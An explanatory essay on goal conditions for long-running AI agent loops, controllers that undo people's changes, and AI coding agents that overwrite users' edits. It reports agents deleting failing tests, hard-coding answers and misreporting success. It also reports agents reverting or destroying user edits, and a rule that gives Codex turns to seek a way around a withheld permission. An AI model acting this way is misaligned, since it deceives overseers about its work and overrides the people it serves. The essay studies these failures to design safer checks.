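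A budget can limit turns, hours, tokens or money. Budgets multiply when agents start other agents. If an agent has 20 turns and starts a helper in each one, and each helper also has 20 turns, the helpers alone can use 400. Macedo therefore recommends capping the product of the limits. He also suggests dividing the total cost by the number of changes that passed the check. If an agent spends $60 in total and three changes pass, each accepted change costs $20. If that figure keeps rising, someone should review the goal.

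Macedo's named endings, such as "blocked" and "out of budget", let an agent finish without claiming to have succeeded. Trail of Bits instead has Codex treat "no bugs found" as an intermediate result and keep searching. This makes sense for the company, since a quick "none" may only mean that the agent stopped early. But some programs may have no bug of the requested kind, and an agent with no acceptable way to report this may present something trivial as a bug. To filter out such findings, the company's project on the Rust compiler required two different models to accept each one and a person to do the final check before submission. An author without such filters should let the agent report that it found nothing, for example with "if you have read every file that handles input and found nothing, stop and list the files you read".

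### Goal commands in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex both have a `/goal` command that keeps the agent working over many turns. A turn is one stretch of work, after which the agent would normally hand control back to the user. The two products differ in who decides that the work is complete.

After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a separate small, fast model, which returns a verdict of "met", "not yet met" or "impossible" with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance. If it is "met" or "impossible", Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved or failed. Claude Code also stops the loop if Claude goes several turns in a row without using a tool.

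This evaluator can't run commands or open files. It sees only the conversation, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that Claude can prove there. A condition such as "all tests in test/auth pass" is suitable, since Claude has to run the tests and the evaluator can then read the results. But the evaluator can miss several things:

- Changes that never appeared in the conversation. A script that rewrites forty files may print only "done".
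- Failures hidden by shortened output. The command `npm test | tail -3` shows only the last three lines, and most command lines will by default return the exit code of `tail`. That code is 0, the usual sign of success, even if the tests failed.
- Changes made after the check, for example by a colleague working on the same files.
- Work that Claude skipped. The evaluator would have to notice that a file is absent from a long conversation.

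For a stricter check, users can set up a Stop hook, which also runs after every turn but can run a script that counts the files or repeats the tests itself.

Users write turn limits into the condition, as in "or stop after 20 turns", and the evaluator judges them from the conversation too. None of its three verdicts means that the run reached its turn limit, so Claude Code may record such a run as achieved. Anyone who relies on that record should read the reason next to it.

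OpenAI added its own `/goal` in April 2026. According to Willison's *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026), Codex keeps working until it judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget. OpenAI's *Prompting* says that the text of the goal serves as both the starting prompt and the criteria Codex uses to decide whether the task is complete. OpenAI also tells users to think of a goal as a background task that they don't need to monitor, since Codex stops when it is confident that it has finished. NolanSmyth and colleagues' results are a reason to be more careful about leaving Codex unmonitored.

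The blogger 60ke analysed the source code behind Codex's `/goal` command in *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*. The working model can change a goal's status only to complete or blocked, and the user decides whether to pause it. When the tokens run out, the software sets the status to budget-limited and tells the model to summarise its progress and leave the user with a next step.

Before marking a goal complete, Codex has to do an audit that "must prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work". Its instructions also forbid it to redefine success as a smaller or easier task. It may mark the goal blocked only if the same obstacle has come up in at least three consecutive turns, which should stop it from giving up too early. But if the obstacle is a permission that somebody withheld on purpose, the rule also gives Codex three turns to look for a way around it.

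Codex can rerun the tests and open files during its audit, which Claude Code's evaluator can't do. But Codex is checking its own work, and Macedo cites research in which a model grading its own work gave it rising scores while the quality stalled or fell. For anything important, a test script that the agent can't edit is better than either kind of check.

### What fifty published loops contain

Many published designs already rely on scripts or fixed rules. Macedo studied fifty specifications from the Loop Library, a public catalogue run by Forward Future. Half mainly use a deterministic test and another 20 percent a fixed rule, so 70 percent rely on checks that can run immediately and unattended. He also found that 74 percent name the ways the work can end, and that 36 percent include human approval, mostly before actions that are destructive or financial, or that affect production or outside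 systems.

One entry in the catalogue has Codex mark each requirement as proved, weak, missing or contradicted. Codex may complete the goal only when every requirement is proved. Otherwise it stops as blocked, stalled or exhausted.

Macedo coded the entries himself and inferred the author's meaning where the text was ambiguous, so another reader might classify some differently. More importantly, he didn't run any of the loops. An agent may still report success when its budget runs out, even if the specification names "exhausted" as an ending. The study therefore can't show that loops with named endings or deterministic tests produce better work. Macedo proposes to test this by running loops on a fixed budget and comparing the cost of each accepted change.

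### Rewriting "make all tests pass"

A test suite is a collection of small programs that each check one behaviour of a larger program. Suppose a project has 412 tests, nine of them fail, and a developer tells an agent to "make all tests pass".

In logical notation the condition is ∀t ∈ T: pass(t), where T is the set of tests. The developer thinks of T as fixed, but the agent can edit it. If it deletes the nine failing tests, the remaining 403 all pass. Deleting all 412 also works, because any statement about every member of an empty set is true. (Some test programs do report an error if they find no tests.)

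Agents sometimes delete tests. In a study for the research organisation Transluce, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In one session, an agent asked to update a set of tests removed one that was failing, then reported the tests as converted, with a green tick. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2 percent of the sessions. At that rate, a team that runs 50 sessions a week would see about one case a week.

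The developer can prevent this by specifying exactly which tests must pass. Let T₀ be the 412 tests in the last commit (saved version of the code) before the agent started. The condition is now ∀t ∈ T₀: pass(t), and deleting a file doesn't remove a test from T₀. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* includes a similar goal for porting a software library to another programming language, where success means passing the library's original tests.

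With all seven questions answered, the goal might read:

> 1. All 412 tests from commit 4f2a9c pass on the new code, and none are skipped.
> 2. To prove this, run `check-original-tests`. It must print "412 passed, 0 failed, 0 skipped" and exit with 0.
> 3. Don't edit the tests, the test settings or the check script. Don't change how other programs call this one.
> 4. Don't change anything unrelated to the nine failures. Ask before adding or upgrading a library.
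> 5. Stop the first time the check passes.
> 6. Stop after 20 turns.
> 7. If the check hasn't passed, don't report success. Report "blocked" if a test seems to contradict the specification, "stalled" if the number of failures hasn't fallen for three turns, or "out of budget" after 20 turns. List the tests that still fail.

The check script makes a fresh copy of the new code, puts the tests and test settings from commit 4f2a9c into it, and runs the tests. The script should be stored where the agent can't edit it, such as on the server that tests every proposed change.

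| What the agent does | "Make all tests pass" | The rewritten goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the nine faults | Success | Success |
| Deletes the nine failing tests | Success | Failure: the script restores the tests |
| Marks them as skipped | Success, in most test programs | Failure: the script restores the tests |
| Changes the answers they expect | Success | Failure: the script restores the old answers |
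| Makes the test command always exit with 0 | Success | Failure: the script uses its own command |
| Writes the nine expected answers into the program | Success | Success |

The "blocked" ending is there because a test can be wrong. If the shop raised its delivery charge from $5 to $6 and a test still expects $5, the agent can't satisfy both the test and the specification. The developer has to correct the test and put the new commit into the goal.

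The last row of the table is still a problem. If a test checks whether the code identifies 2024 as a leap year, the agent can add a line that returns "yes" for 2024 and leave the faulty calculation as it was. Macedo recommends judging the result on cases the agent didn't work with. A hidden test for 2028 would expose this, and one for 2100, which isn't a leap year, would also catch code that only checks whether the year is divisible by four.

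## How automatic controllers undo people's changes

The company's web service runs as three copies, which together can handle 300 requests a second. One evening a newspaper links to the site and demand rises to 900, so two out of three requests fail. An engineer raises the number of copies to ten by hand, which increases capacity to 1,000 requests a second, and the errors stop. But she doesn't edit the file, where the declared number is still three. On its next pass, the controller compares that number with the ten running copies and removes seven. Capacity falls back to 300, and two out of three requests fail again.

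The controller is correctly following the same rule as when a copy crashed, but now there are seven copies too many instead of one too few. The engineer, though, sees seven healthy copies disappear for no obvious reason, and she may waste time looking for a crash.

In many installations this involves two loops. Kubernetes stores a record of the desired count, and the command `kubectl scale` changes that record, so Kubernetes starts seven more copies. Under an arrangement called GitOps, a second program, such as Flux or Argo CD, keeps the record identical to a file in Git, the version-control system where the team stores its declarations. The second program changes the record back to three, and Kubernetes removes the seven new copies.

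### What the difference leaves out

The controller subtracts the actual number of copies from the desired number, 3 − 10 = −7, and removes seven. It would do the same if the engineer had typed 10 by mistake, if a faulty script had added the copies, or if an intruder had started them to run up the bill. In those cases, removing seven copies is right. The two numbers don't show who made the change or why, so no rule that uses only these numbers can remove the intruder's copies and keep the engineer's.

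The design avoids the problem by assuming that every legitimate change goes through the declaration. If that is true, any other difference is a fault, and the controller can safely remove it.

Engineers often have good reasons to break this assumption. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, describe three situations from interviews with a major cloud provider. During an incident, engineers need a fix immediately. When tuning performance, they try many values, and editing and deploying a file for each is much slower than clicking a button. When debugging a live system, they switch on extra logging that the files don't provide for. In each case, drift remains if nobody copies the change into the files afterwards, and the team that maintains the files may not know about it.

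The reversal can also come much later. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Why IaC Stays Even When the Cloud Tracks Its Own State*, gives the example of an engineer who changes a setting to end a late-night incident but doesn't record the change. Months later an automation script overwrites the setting, and the same incident happens again. Treating the live system as correct would instead make every temporary fix part of the design.

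### How Terraform, Argo CD and Flux treat drift

Terraform is the most widely used program for managing cloud infrastructure from files. As Yang and colleagues explain, `terraform plan` lists the actions that would make the cloud match the files, and `terraform apply` carries them out. A hand-edited setting therefore stays in place until the next apply. That might be three weeks later, when a colleague changes an unrelated network rule and overlooks the line in a long plan that shows the edit being undone.

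Terraform only checks resources in its own records. If the engineer had created seven separate machines in the cloud provider's web console, Terraform wouldn't have found them. They would have kept serving requests, but also kept costing money after the rush.

Argo CD can apply changes from Git automatically. According to its *Automated Sync Policy*, a change to the live system doesn't trigger this by default, and Argo CD normally synchronises only once for each commit. The ten copies would therefore survive until somebody committed a change, even an unrelated one. With the `selfHeal` setting on, Argo CD also undoes live changes, by default after five seconds, so the new copies might not finish starting. With `selfHeal` off, Argo CD can still undo a hand edit if the application draws on several sources, because a change in one source can cause the whole application to synchronise. The documentation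 suggests disabling automatic synchronisation in such cases.

Flux routinely corrects drift in plain configuration files. An example in its documentation checks for drift and corrects it every ten minutes, and according to its FAQ, Flux will undo edits made with `kubectl`. But for software installed through Helm, a packaging system for Kubernetes, Flux's developers added drift detection as an option. *Cluster-state drift detection* (hiddeco, 2023) announced two modes: `enabled`, which corrects drift, and `warn`, which only reports it.

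| Tool | What happens to a hand-edited value | How to get a report without a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Terraform | It survives until the next apply | Run `plan` and don't run `apply` |
| Argo CD, automatic synchronisation | It usually survives until the next commit | Turn automatic synchronisation off |
| Argo CD, with `selfHeal` | Argo CD reverses it, by default after five seconds | Turn `selfHeal` and automatic synchronisation off |
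| Flux, plain configuration files | Flux reverses it at the next interval | Suspend Flux and compare with `kubectl diff` |
| Flux, Helm packages | It depends on the drift detection mode | Set the mode to `warn` |

Engineers can also pause correction during an emergency. GitLab's *Incident Response* warns that Flux can undo ad-hoc fixes and so keep engineers from ending an incident. It tells them to suspend Flux for the affected service, make their changes, and resume Flux afterwards. It adds that other controllers, such as one that adjusts memory, remain active. If nobody has changed the three in the file to ten by the time the engineer resumes Flux, Flux will cut the ten copies back to three.

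### Comparing three values

A program can also store the last value it applied and compare it with the live value and the one in the new file. The standard Kubernetes command `kubectl apply` does this. Kubernetes documents the calculation, which has two main steps:

1. Find the fields that were in the last applied file but are missing from the new one, and clear them.
2. Find the fields in the new file whose values differ from the live ones, and set them to the values in the file.

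It leaves a field alone if neither file contains it. Applied to the number of copies, the rules give these results:

| Last applied | Live | New file | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 3 | An engineer raised the count by hand | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | The author lowered the count in the file | 3 |
| Nothing | 10 | Nothing | An engineer raised a count that no file contained | 10 |
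| 3 | 10 | Nothing | An engineer raised the count, then the author removed the line | 1, the default |

The first two rows have different histories but the same result. The three values would be enough to tell them apart, because in the first row the live value no longer matches the last applied one, so something must have changed it in between. But `kubectl apply` uses the last applied value only to find fields that have been removed from the file. If the file contains a value for a field, the command uses the file's value. Git also compares both versions with an earlier one when it merges two people's edits to a document, but it would keep the ten in the first row because only one side had changed the number.

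Even a rule like Git's couldn't distinguish a 10 that the engineer set deliberately from one entered by mistake or set by an intruder, because all three would appear as "last applied 3, live 10, new file 3".

Whether an addition to a list survives can depend on the kind of list. In one of Kubernetes' examples, the last applied file gives a program the options a and b, somebody adds d on the live system, and the new file contains a and c. Kubernetes replaces the whole list, so d is gone. But if somebody adds a helper program to the live list of programs, it survives, because Kubernetes matches the items in that list by name and ignores names that it never applied.

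### An autoscaler and a fixed count

The same mechanism can make two programs undo each other's changes indefinitely. Suppose the company installs an autoscaler but leaves the number three in the file. The autoscaler aims for 90 requests a second per copy, so at 900 requests a second it sets the count to 900 / 90 = 10. Every ten minutes Flux sets the count back to three, and the autoscaler raises it again.

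The default limits in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* let the autoscaler add four copies or double the current number, whichever gives more, every 15 seconds. It can therefore go from three copies to seven, and then to ten 15 seconds later. If each new copy takes two minutes to start, the service is short of capacity for more than two minutes out of every ten.

If each controller ran alone, one would settle at three copies and the other at ten. In the terms of Burgess's two conditions, these counts are their fixed points. No count is a fixed point of both, so the pair never settles. Kubernetes' autoscaler has settings that damp its own swings, such as using the highest recommendation from the past five minutes when deciding whether to remove copies, but they don't stop another program from writing to the same field.

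Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) describes the reverse conflict, in which a file set the number of copies higher than the autoscaler did. Flux raised the count, and the cluster added a machine to make room. The autoscaler then lowered the count to its minimum, which left the new machine idle, and another program removed it. This repeated at every interval until the team had a serious incident.

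The usual remedy is to remove the value from the file so that only the autoscaler sets it. Alibaba Cloud's *Prevent Argo CD from overwriting HPA replica counts* recommends this for applications that start with one copy, because Argo CD synchronises only the fields present in Git. For Helm packages, Flux's *Helm Releases* shows a configuration that corrects drift in everything except the number of copies.

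Flux's 2026 release extends such exceptions to plain configuration files. Before that, according to the Flux project, users had to turn off drift correction for a whole group of resources or exclude an entire resource. A team that wanted Flux to leave one number unchanged therefore lost drift correction for every other setting around it. The new rules also help when another program manages a single entry in a settings file and Flux manages the rest.

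Cascarano suggests a more thorough solution in the Google podcast, in which each process supplies the part of the intended state it is responsible for. One system then combines the parts and rolls out the result, so no two programs write to the live service independently.

Kubernetes' autoscaler stops adjusting the replica count if somebody sets it to zero while the autoscaler's minimum is higher. It resumes when somebody changes either number. A person can therefore pause the autoscaler without editing its configuration, but only by setting the count to zero. If they set it to ten, the autoscaler will adjust it as usual.

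### Field ownership and forced writes

The ownership records in Kubernetes' Server-Side Apply make some overwriting visible before it happens. Suppose Flux owns the number of copies and has set it to three. If the engineer applies a file with ten in it, Kubernetes refuses the request and reports a conflict. According to Kubernetes, she can respond in three ways:

- force the write, which sets the value to ten and makes her tool the only owner;
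- remove the number from her file, which leaves the three in place and gives up any claim to it;
- change her own number to three, which makes her tool a joint owner.

However, only apply requests cause conflicts. Ownership never blocks an ordinary update, such as the one `kubectl scale` makes, and the tool that makes the update takes over ownership. So the engineer can scale to ten without any warning that Flux manages the number.

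The next time Flux applies its count of three, it runs into a conflict because her tool now owns the field. A cautious program could stop and report the conflict, but Kubernetes strongly recommends that controllers always force conflicts on objects they own and manage, because they may not be able to resolve the conflicts themselves. A controller that follows this advice sets the count to three and takes back ownership of the field.

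Strimzi (2026), a project for running the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, uses a compromise. Its controller first tries to write without force. If there is a conflict, it logs the conflict and then forces its own value over what the other program or person wrote. The engineer still loses her change, but she can read the log to find out why.

People have sometimes had little more control than controllers over how conflicting changes are handled. A developer writing for Kubernetes (2022) complained that the command-line tool `kubectl` could only fail on conflicts or overwrite everything "without showing any mercy". The underlying interface lets a program decide whether to overwrite each field, so he used it directly.

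Kubernetes's ownership records supply some of the information that a comparison of desired and actual state leaves out. They include which tool made the last change, when, and whether it was an apply or an update, but not the reason for it. By default, anyone who applies a file with `kubectl` is recorded as "kubectl", so an engineer and an intruder using the same command would appear under the same name.

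### The AWS outage of October 2025

A program can also overwrite a newer decision if it checks for one too early. This happened at AWS on 19 October 2025, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database. To connect to it, they look up its name in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses.

One program, the Planner, regularly produced plans for which addresses each name should lead to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently to put the newest plan into effect. The outage began when two Enactors, here called A and B, got out of step. With invented plan numbers, the sequence was:

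1. Enactor A checked that plan 100 was newer than the plan in force. It was, so A began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many more plans. Enactor B picked up plan 110 and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. B started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. A reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced plan 110 with plan 100. Its check from step 1 was out of date by then.
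5. B's clean-up deleted plan 100, and with it every network address for DynamoDB in that region.

The automation couldn't repair the damage on a later pass, because deleting the active plan had left the system in a state that blocked further updates. Engineers had to restore the records by hand and finished at 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the outage began. Some other AWS services had problems until the following afternoon. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the fault before switching them on again.

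A's update was a *stale write*, meaning it was based on an old reading and erased changes made since then. A check at the start can't prevent this if something changes between the check and the write. The check has to be part of the write itself, for example "replace the current plan only if it is still the one I checked". With this condition, A's write would have failed in step 4 and plan 110 would have remained.

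An AI agent that reads a document, works on it for ten minutes and then saves its version runs the same risk. AWS's problem was simpler in one respect, because both plans came from the same Planner and had a clear order, so a program could determine which one should take effect. If a user rewrites a paragraph while an agent is editing it, the later version isn't necessarily better, and the right result may combine the two. The Enactors also didn't erase anything a person had changed by hand, so the outage is evidence about stale writes but not about automation undoing people's changes.

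### China Airlines flight 140

On 26 April 1994, an autopilot worked against a pilot on China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan. The first officer was flying by hand. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), he accidentally triggered a lever that put the aircraft into go-around mode, in which it abandons the landing and climbs. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the mode. Thirteen seconds after he triggered the lever, the crew switched on both autopilots while go-around mode was still active.

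The first officer kept pushing the control column forward to get back down to the landing path. This moved the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tail, to lower the nose. The autopilot was set to climb, so it countered by tilting the much larger horizontal stabilizer, to which the elevators are attached, to raise the nose. In about 18 seconds the stabilizer moved from −5.3 to −12.3 degrees, close to its nose-up limit.

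The two inputs roughly cancelled each other out, and the aircraft continued to descend. The autopilots were on for only about 30 seconds, but the stabilizer stayed where they had left it. When the captain took over and decided to climb after all, the extra engine thrust pushed the nose up further. The aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed, stalled and crashed. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

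In a letter of August 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) explained why pushing the column hadn't switched the autopilot off. A force of about 33 pounds would have disconnected it above 1,500 feet, but not below that height in landing or go-around mode. The autopilot also moved the stabilizer without a sound or a warning light. The NTSB thought an automatic disconnection or an alert would probably have prevented the accident, and noted that Boeing and Douglas aircraft had several ways to disconnect an autopilot at any height. In 1991, the crew of an Airbus A310 approaching Moscow had unknowingly worked against the autopilot in the same way, but they regained control.

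The autopilot was one of several causes. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve factors, including the accidental use of the lever, poor coordination between the pilots, the captain's delay in taking over, and unclear manuals. The pilots' manual included an instruction not to override the autopilot. In 1993 Airbus had issued a modification that would disconnect the autopilot when a pilot applied force to the controls above 400 feet, but hadn't made it mandatory, and the airline hadn't installed it on this aircraft.

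The NTSB's two remedies are the most useful part of the case for anyone designing a system that shares control with a person. The system can disengage when the person pushes back hard enough, or at least make it obvious that it is opposing them, but the controller that removed the engineer's seven copies did neither.

An AI agent can ask people what they want and read a message explaining a change, whereas the autopilot followed fixed rules and couldn't ask the first officer whether he wanted to land. The plane also crashed about a minute and a half after the lever was triggered, while someone working with a coding agent can usually stop it and restore an earlier version. Stopping the agent and reversing its work is less often possible if it is sending payments or deleting data.

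### Why teams still want automatic correction

Despite such cases, many teams choose to turn on automatic correction. Big Bang's *0006 drift detection*, a decision document for a US defence software platform, makes Flux's drift correction the default for all packages to avoid unexpected problems from "unauthorized or undocumented changes". It lets teams exempt a package or a single field, and it sets some newer packages to `warn` until the developers have fully tested them.

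The most obvious benefit is that controllers undo simple mistakes. If somebody types 30 copies instead of 3, a controller that corrects drift every ten minutes will remove the extra copies within ten minutes, even if nobody notices the error. Emergency changes are especially prone to such errors. Cascarano warns in the Google podcast that a script written in a hurry can affect far more than its author intended and make an outage worse.

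Undocumented differences cause harm more slowly. Yamaguchi describes how, before declarative tools covered whole systems, planned settings, console changes and temporary fixes accumulated on the same machines, and nobody could tell them apart. A team in that position can't rebuild a lost machine with confidence, because some of what made it work was never written down. Regular correction exposes such a change while the person who made it still remembers the reason, though it may break something in the process.

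Correction also limits tampering. If an intruder opens a network port by hand, the controller closes it on the next pass. But he may be able to suspend the controller first, as GitLab's engineers do in an incident. And if he can edit the declaration, the controller will open the port and reopen it whenever an engineer closes it by hand.

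## What AI agents do when a user edits the same work

An online shop asks an AI agent to add a paragraph about gift cards to its returns page. At 10:00 the agent reads the page, which gives customers 30 days to return an item. At 10:04 an employee changes 30 days to 60. At 10:06 the agent saves the page with its new paragraph, and the return period is 30 days again.

This can happen in two ways, and the employee sees the same page in both cases. The agent may not have looked at the page after 10:00, so it saved its own copy with the old figure, which is a stale write like the one in the AWS outage. Or the agent may have reread the page at 10:05, noticed the 60, found 30 in the staff handbook and changed the page back. That is *interference*, in which an agent prevents or reverses changes by others because they depart from its reference state.

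An agent can overwrite a user's edit because it is working from an old version, or because it has read the edit and disagrees with it. Checking for a newer version before writing prevents the first kind of overwrite but not the second. Instructing the agent to respect other people's edits may reduce the second kind, but the agent can't follow that instruction for an edit it doesn't know about.

The agent's log usually helps to distinguish a stale write from an intentional overwrite. If the agent last read the page before the user's edit, it made a stale write. If it read the page between the edit and its own save, it had the new figure available, but this doesn't prove intent, since a language model may also copy an old passage from earlier in the conversation.

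### How SWE-Touch plants a faulty edit

Users often change files during a session. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents, and found changes attributed to the user in 59.0 percent of them. This figure includes edits to files the agent never touched, and it doesn't measure how often agents undo users' changes.

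Tan and colleagues built SWE-Touch, a benchmark released in August 2026, to study how agents respond to a user's edits. The main version uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, with tests that check each repair. The agent works alone in one condition, while in the other a simulated user makes an incorrect change to the code as the agent works.

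Tan and colleagues call this change a *Counter-Edit*. It is a small, plausible edit to the program's code, close to the place that needs repair, which conflicts with the repair. GPT-5.5 wrote the edits, which average seven lines, and could see the correct repair while doing so. A fully validated edit meets three conditions:

- with only the user's edit, the tests for the bug fail;
- with only the correct repair, they pass;
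- with both, they fail.

The third condition prevents an agent from succeeding by just adding the correct repair to the user's edit. For 150 of the 200 tasks, the edit met all three conditions. For 42, the correct repair no longer fit the edited code, so nobody could test the combination. The last eight tasks had no usable edit, and the agent received only messages.

The software inserted the edit when the agent opened or changed the surrounding code. It did this up to three times, restoring the edit if the agent had removed it. Each time, the simulated user, who was sincere and confident but mistaken, also sent the agent a message. In the first message, the user asked the agent to build on the edit, and in the third, the user insisted that the agent stop reverting it. Because of these messages, SWE-Touch mostly tests how agents respond to edits they have been told about, and it provides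 little evidence about stale writes.

In one task, the web framework Django saved a renamed record to the default database instead of the one it was working on. The fix is to name the right database in the save command. The simulated user added lines above that command that stop the program early on every database except the default. MiniMax M2.7, which had solved this task when working alone, corrected the save command and confirmed that the correction was there. It still failed the tests, because the user's lines kept the program from reaching the corrected command on any other database.

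### How often the faulty edit changed the result

Tan and colleagues tested nine models, with three runs per task in each condition. The average success rate fell from 74.2 percent to 66.5 percent. The last column of the table counts a task as solved if at least two of the three runs succeeded.

| Model | Success rate alone | Success rate with the faulty edit | Solved tasks overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
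| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 7 of 173 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | 8 of 160 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | 15 of 154 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | 25 of 150 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | 33 of 152 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | 18 of 141 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | 28 of 151 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | 34 of 155 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | 47 of 120 |

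Nine models each attempted 200 tasks, for 1,800 model-task pairs. Working alone, the models solved 1,356 pairs. In the faulty-edit condition, they failed 215 of those, or 15.9 percent, but solved 71 pairs they had failed alone. An agent's results vary from run to run, so some of the 215 failures would probably have happened without any edit. The net loss is 144 pairs, or 8 percent of the 1,800.

The interruption itself doesn't seem to lower success rates. When the simulated user contributed a small, correct part of the repair, the average success rate of seven models changed by only 0.1 points, compared with a 7.2-point drop for the same models when the edits were faulty. The comparison is imperfect because the user made the helpful edit once but the faulty one up to three times. In a smaller experiment with one faulty edit per task, MiniMax M2.7 still lost 12 points, though GLM 5.1 gained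 1.5.

That experiment also tested the user's edits and messages separately. Messages without an edit had little consistent effect on the four models, while silent edits lowered the success rate of all four by 1.0 to 9.5 points. So the losses don't come mainly from the user persuading the agent.

The average loss was smaller on two collections of longer tasks, at 4.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.4 on DeepSWE. Claude Opus 4.8 lost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 points on DeepSWE, but each collection contributed only 25 tasks with two runs each, so 10 points is five runs.

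### Keeping the edit or removing it

Tan and colleagues also examined 526 runs in which a model failed a task with the faulty edit but had solved it alone. In 63.3 percent of these, the user's faulty code was still active at the end. In 13.9 percent, the agent had replaced it with something else that was wrong, and in 11.6 percent it had repaired only part of the connected code. These percentages apply only to the failed runs, not to all runs with a faulty edit.

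MiniMax M2.7, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept the faulty code in more than 70 percent of their examined failures. Claude Opus 4.8 kept it in 17.2 percent of its examined failures and more often replaced it with a wrong fix of its own (37.9 percent).

A separate sample of 90 runs, ten per model, included successes as well as failures. AI judges sorted what each agent did after the user's last edit:

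- In 64 runs the agent *counteracted* the edit, by removing or replacing it or by starting work that went against it.
- In 25 runs it *followed* the edit, by keeping it or building on it.
- In one run it made *no commitment*, meaning that it inspected the edit without acting for or against it.

Of the 64 runs that counteracted the faulty edit, 46 succeeded and 18 (28 percent) still failed. Only one of the other 26 runs succeeded. Removing the edit was therefore almost always necessary for success in this sample, but it didn't guarantee it. The researchers deliberately picked roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so 64 out of 90 isn't an estimate of how often agents remove faulty edits in general.

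An agent can also reject what the user tells it and still keep the user's mistake. In another Django task, Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed the user's messages as a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack an agent. It then fixed the bug correctly but left three copies of the user's block after the fix, which added a "delete" box where there shouldn't be one. Claude's own check reported success because the check counted the box as intended behaviour.

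SWE-Touch can't tell us how often agents undo *good* edits. An agent that removed every user edit on sight could score very well with faulty edits. It could also score well with helpful ones, as long as it then wrote the repair itself, because the tests grade only the final code. In fact, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score and typically undid the edit with a Git command before rewriting the code. A user whose edit was right would find this infuriating. (Newer models have since replaced both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the losses at the top of the table may be smaller today.)

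### Tests that reward keeping the edit

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test of whether models overwrite user changes and data planted in their tasks. GPT-5.5 avoided overwriting them 88 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 81 percent for Terra and 73 percent for Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models. The models both avoided overwriting them and completed the task correctly much less often, at 44, 44, 37 and 32 percent, respectively. The tasks were difficult, so many of those failures may have been unrelated to the planted changes.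 OpenAI also designed the changes to be hard to avoid, so Sol's 17 percent overwrite rate isn't the rate at which users lose work.

GPT-5.5 did comparatively well on both tests. Faulty edits hurt its performance only slightly in SWE-Touch, and it had the best score for leaving user changes alone in OpenAI's test. The tests differ too much for a firm conclusion, but an agent may be able to resist bad edits without destroying good ones.

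### Outdated instructions and visible history

An agent can also reverse people's work because its declaration is out of date. Many coding agents start by reading an instruction file with the project's conventions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code followed different conventions from those in this file, as if the team had changed the code and forgotten to update the file. They then asked the agents to add a feature.

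OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, rewrote existing code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, although nobody had asked it to. It typically removed about 200 lines, and the project's original tests failed after 17 of the rewrites. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, never rewrote existing code, but most of its new code followed the file, even though it pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs.

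Codex behaved like the controller that removed seven healthy copies because a file still contained the number three. Unlike the controller, a language model can follow an exception written in plain English. When Xu and Wu added one sentence giving existing code precedence over documentation, the rewrites stopped. But they only tested projects where the documentation was outdated. If a team has just agreed on a new convention and written it down, the same sentence would make the agent keep following the old one.

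In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had two agents with different tasks take turns on the same code. The later agent overwrote its predecessor's work in 30 percent of handovers when it could see the edit history, including who had made each edit, and in 15 percent when it could not. The transcripts suggest that agents with the history often compared the earlier edits with their own task, took them for incorrect attempts at it, and replaced them. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and extended it.

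Both parties in that experiment were agents, and an agent may treat a person's edits differently. Still, showing an agent what has changed makes a stale write less likely but may make interference more likely, so adding a change history without testing its effect would be unwise.

### What Cursor's users report

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In the forum thread *Agent reverts my manual edits in between queries*, a user describes asking the agent for some code, correcting its wording by hand, and then asking the agent to extend it. The agent often put the old wording back. A staff member called this a known issue. Between requests, the agent receives a list of the user's manual changes and an instruction to leave them alone, but the instruction is "still a guideline, not a hard rule".

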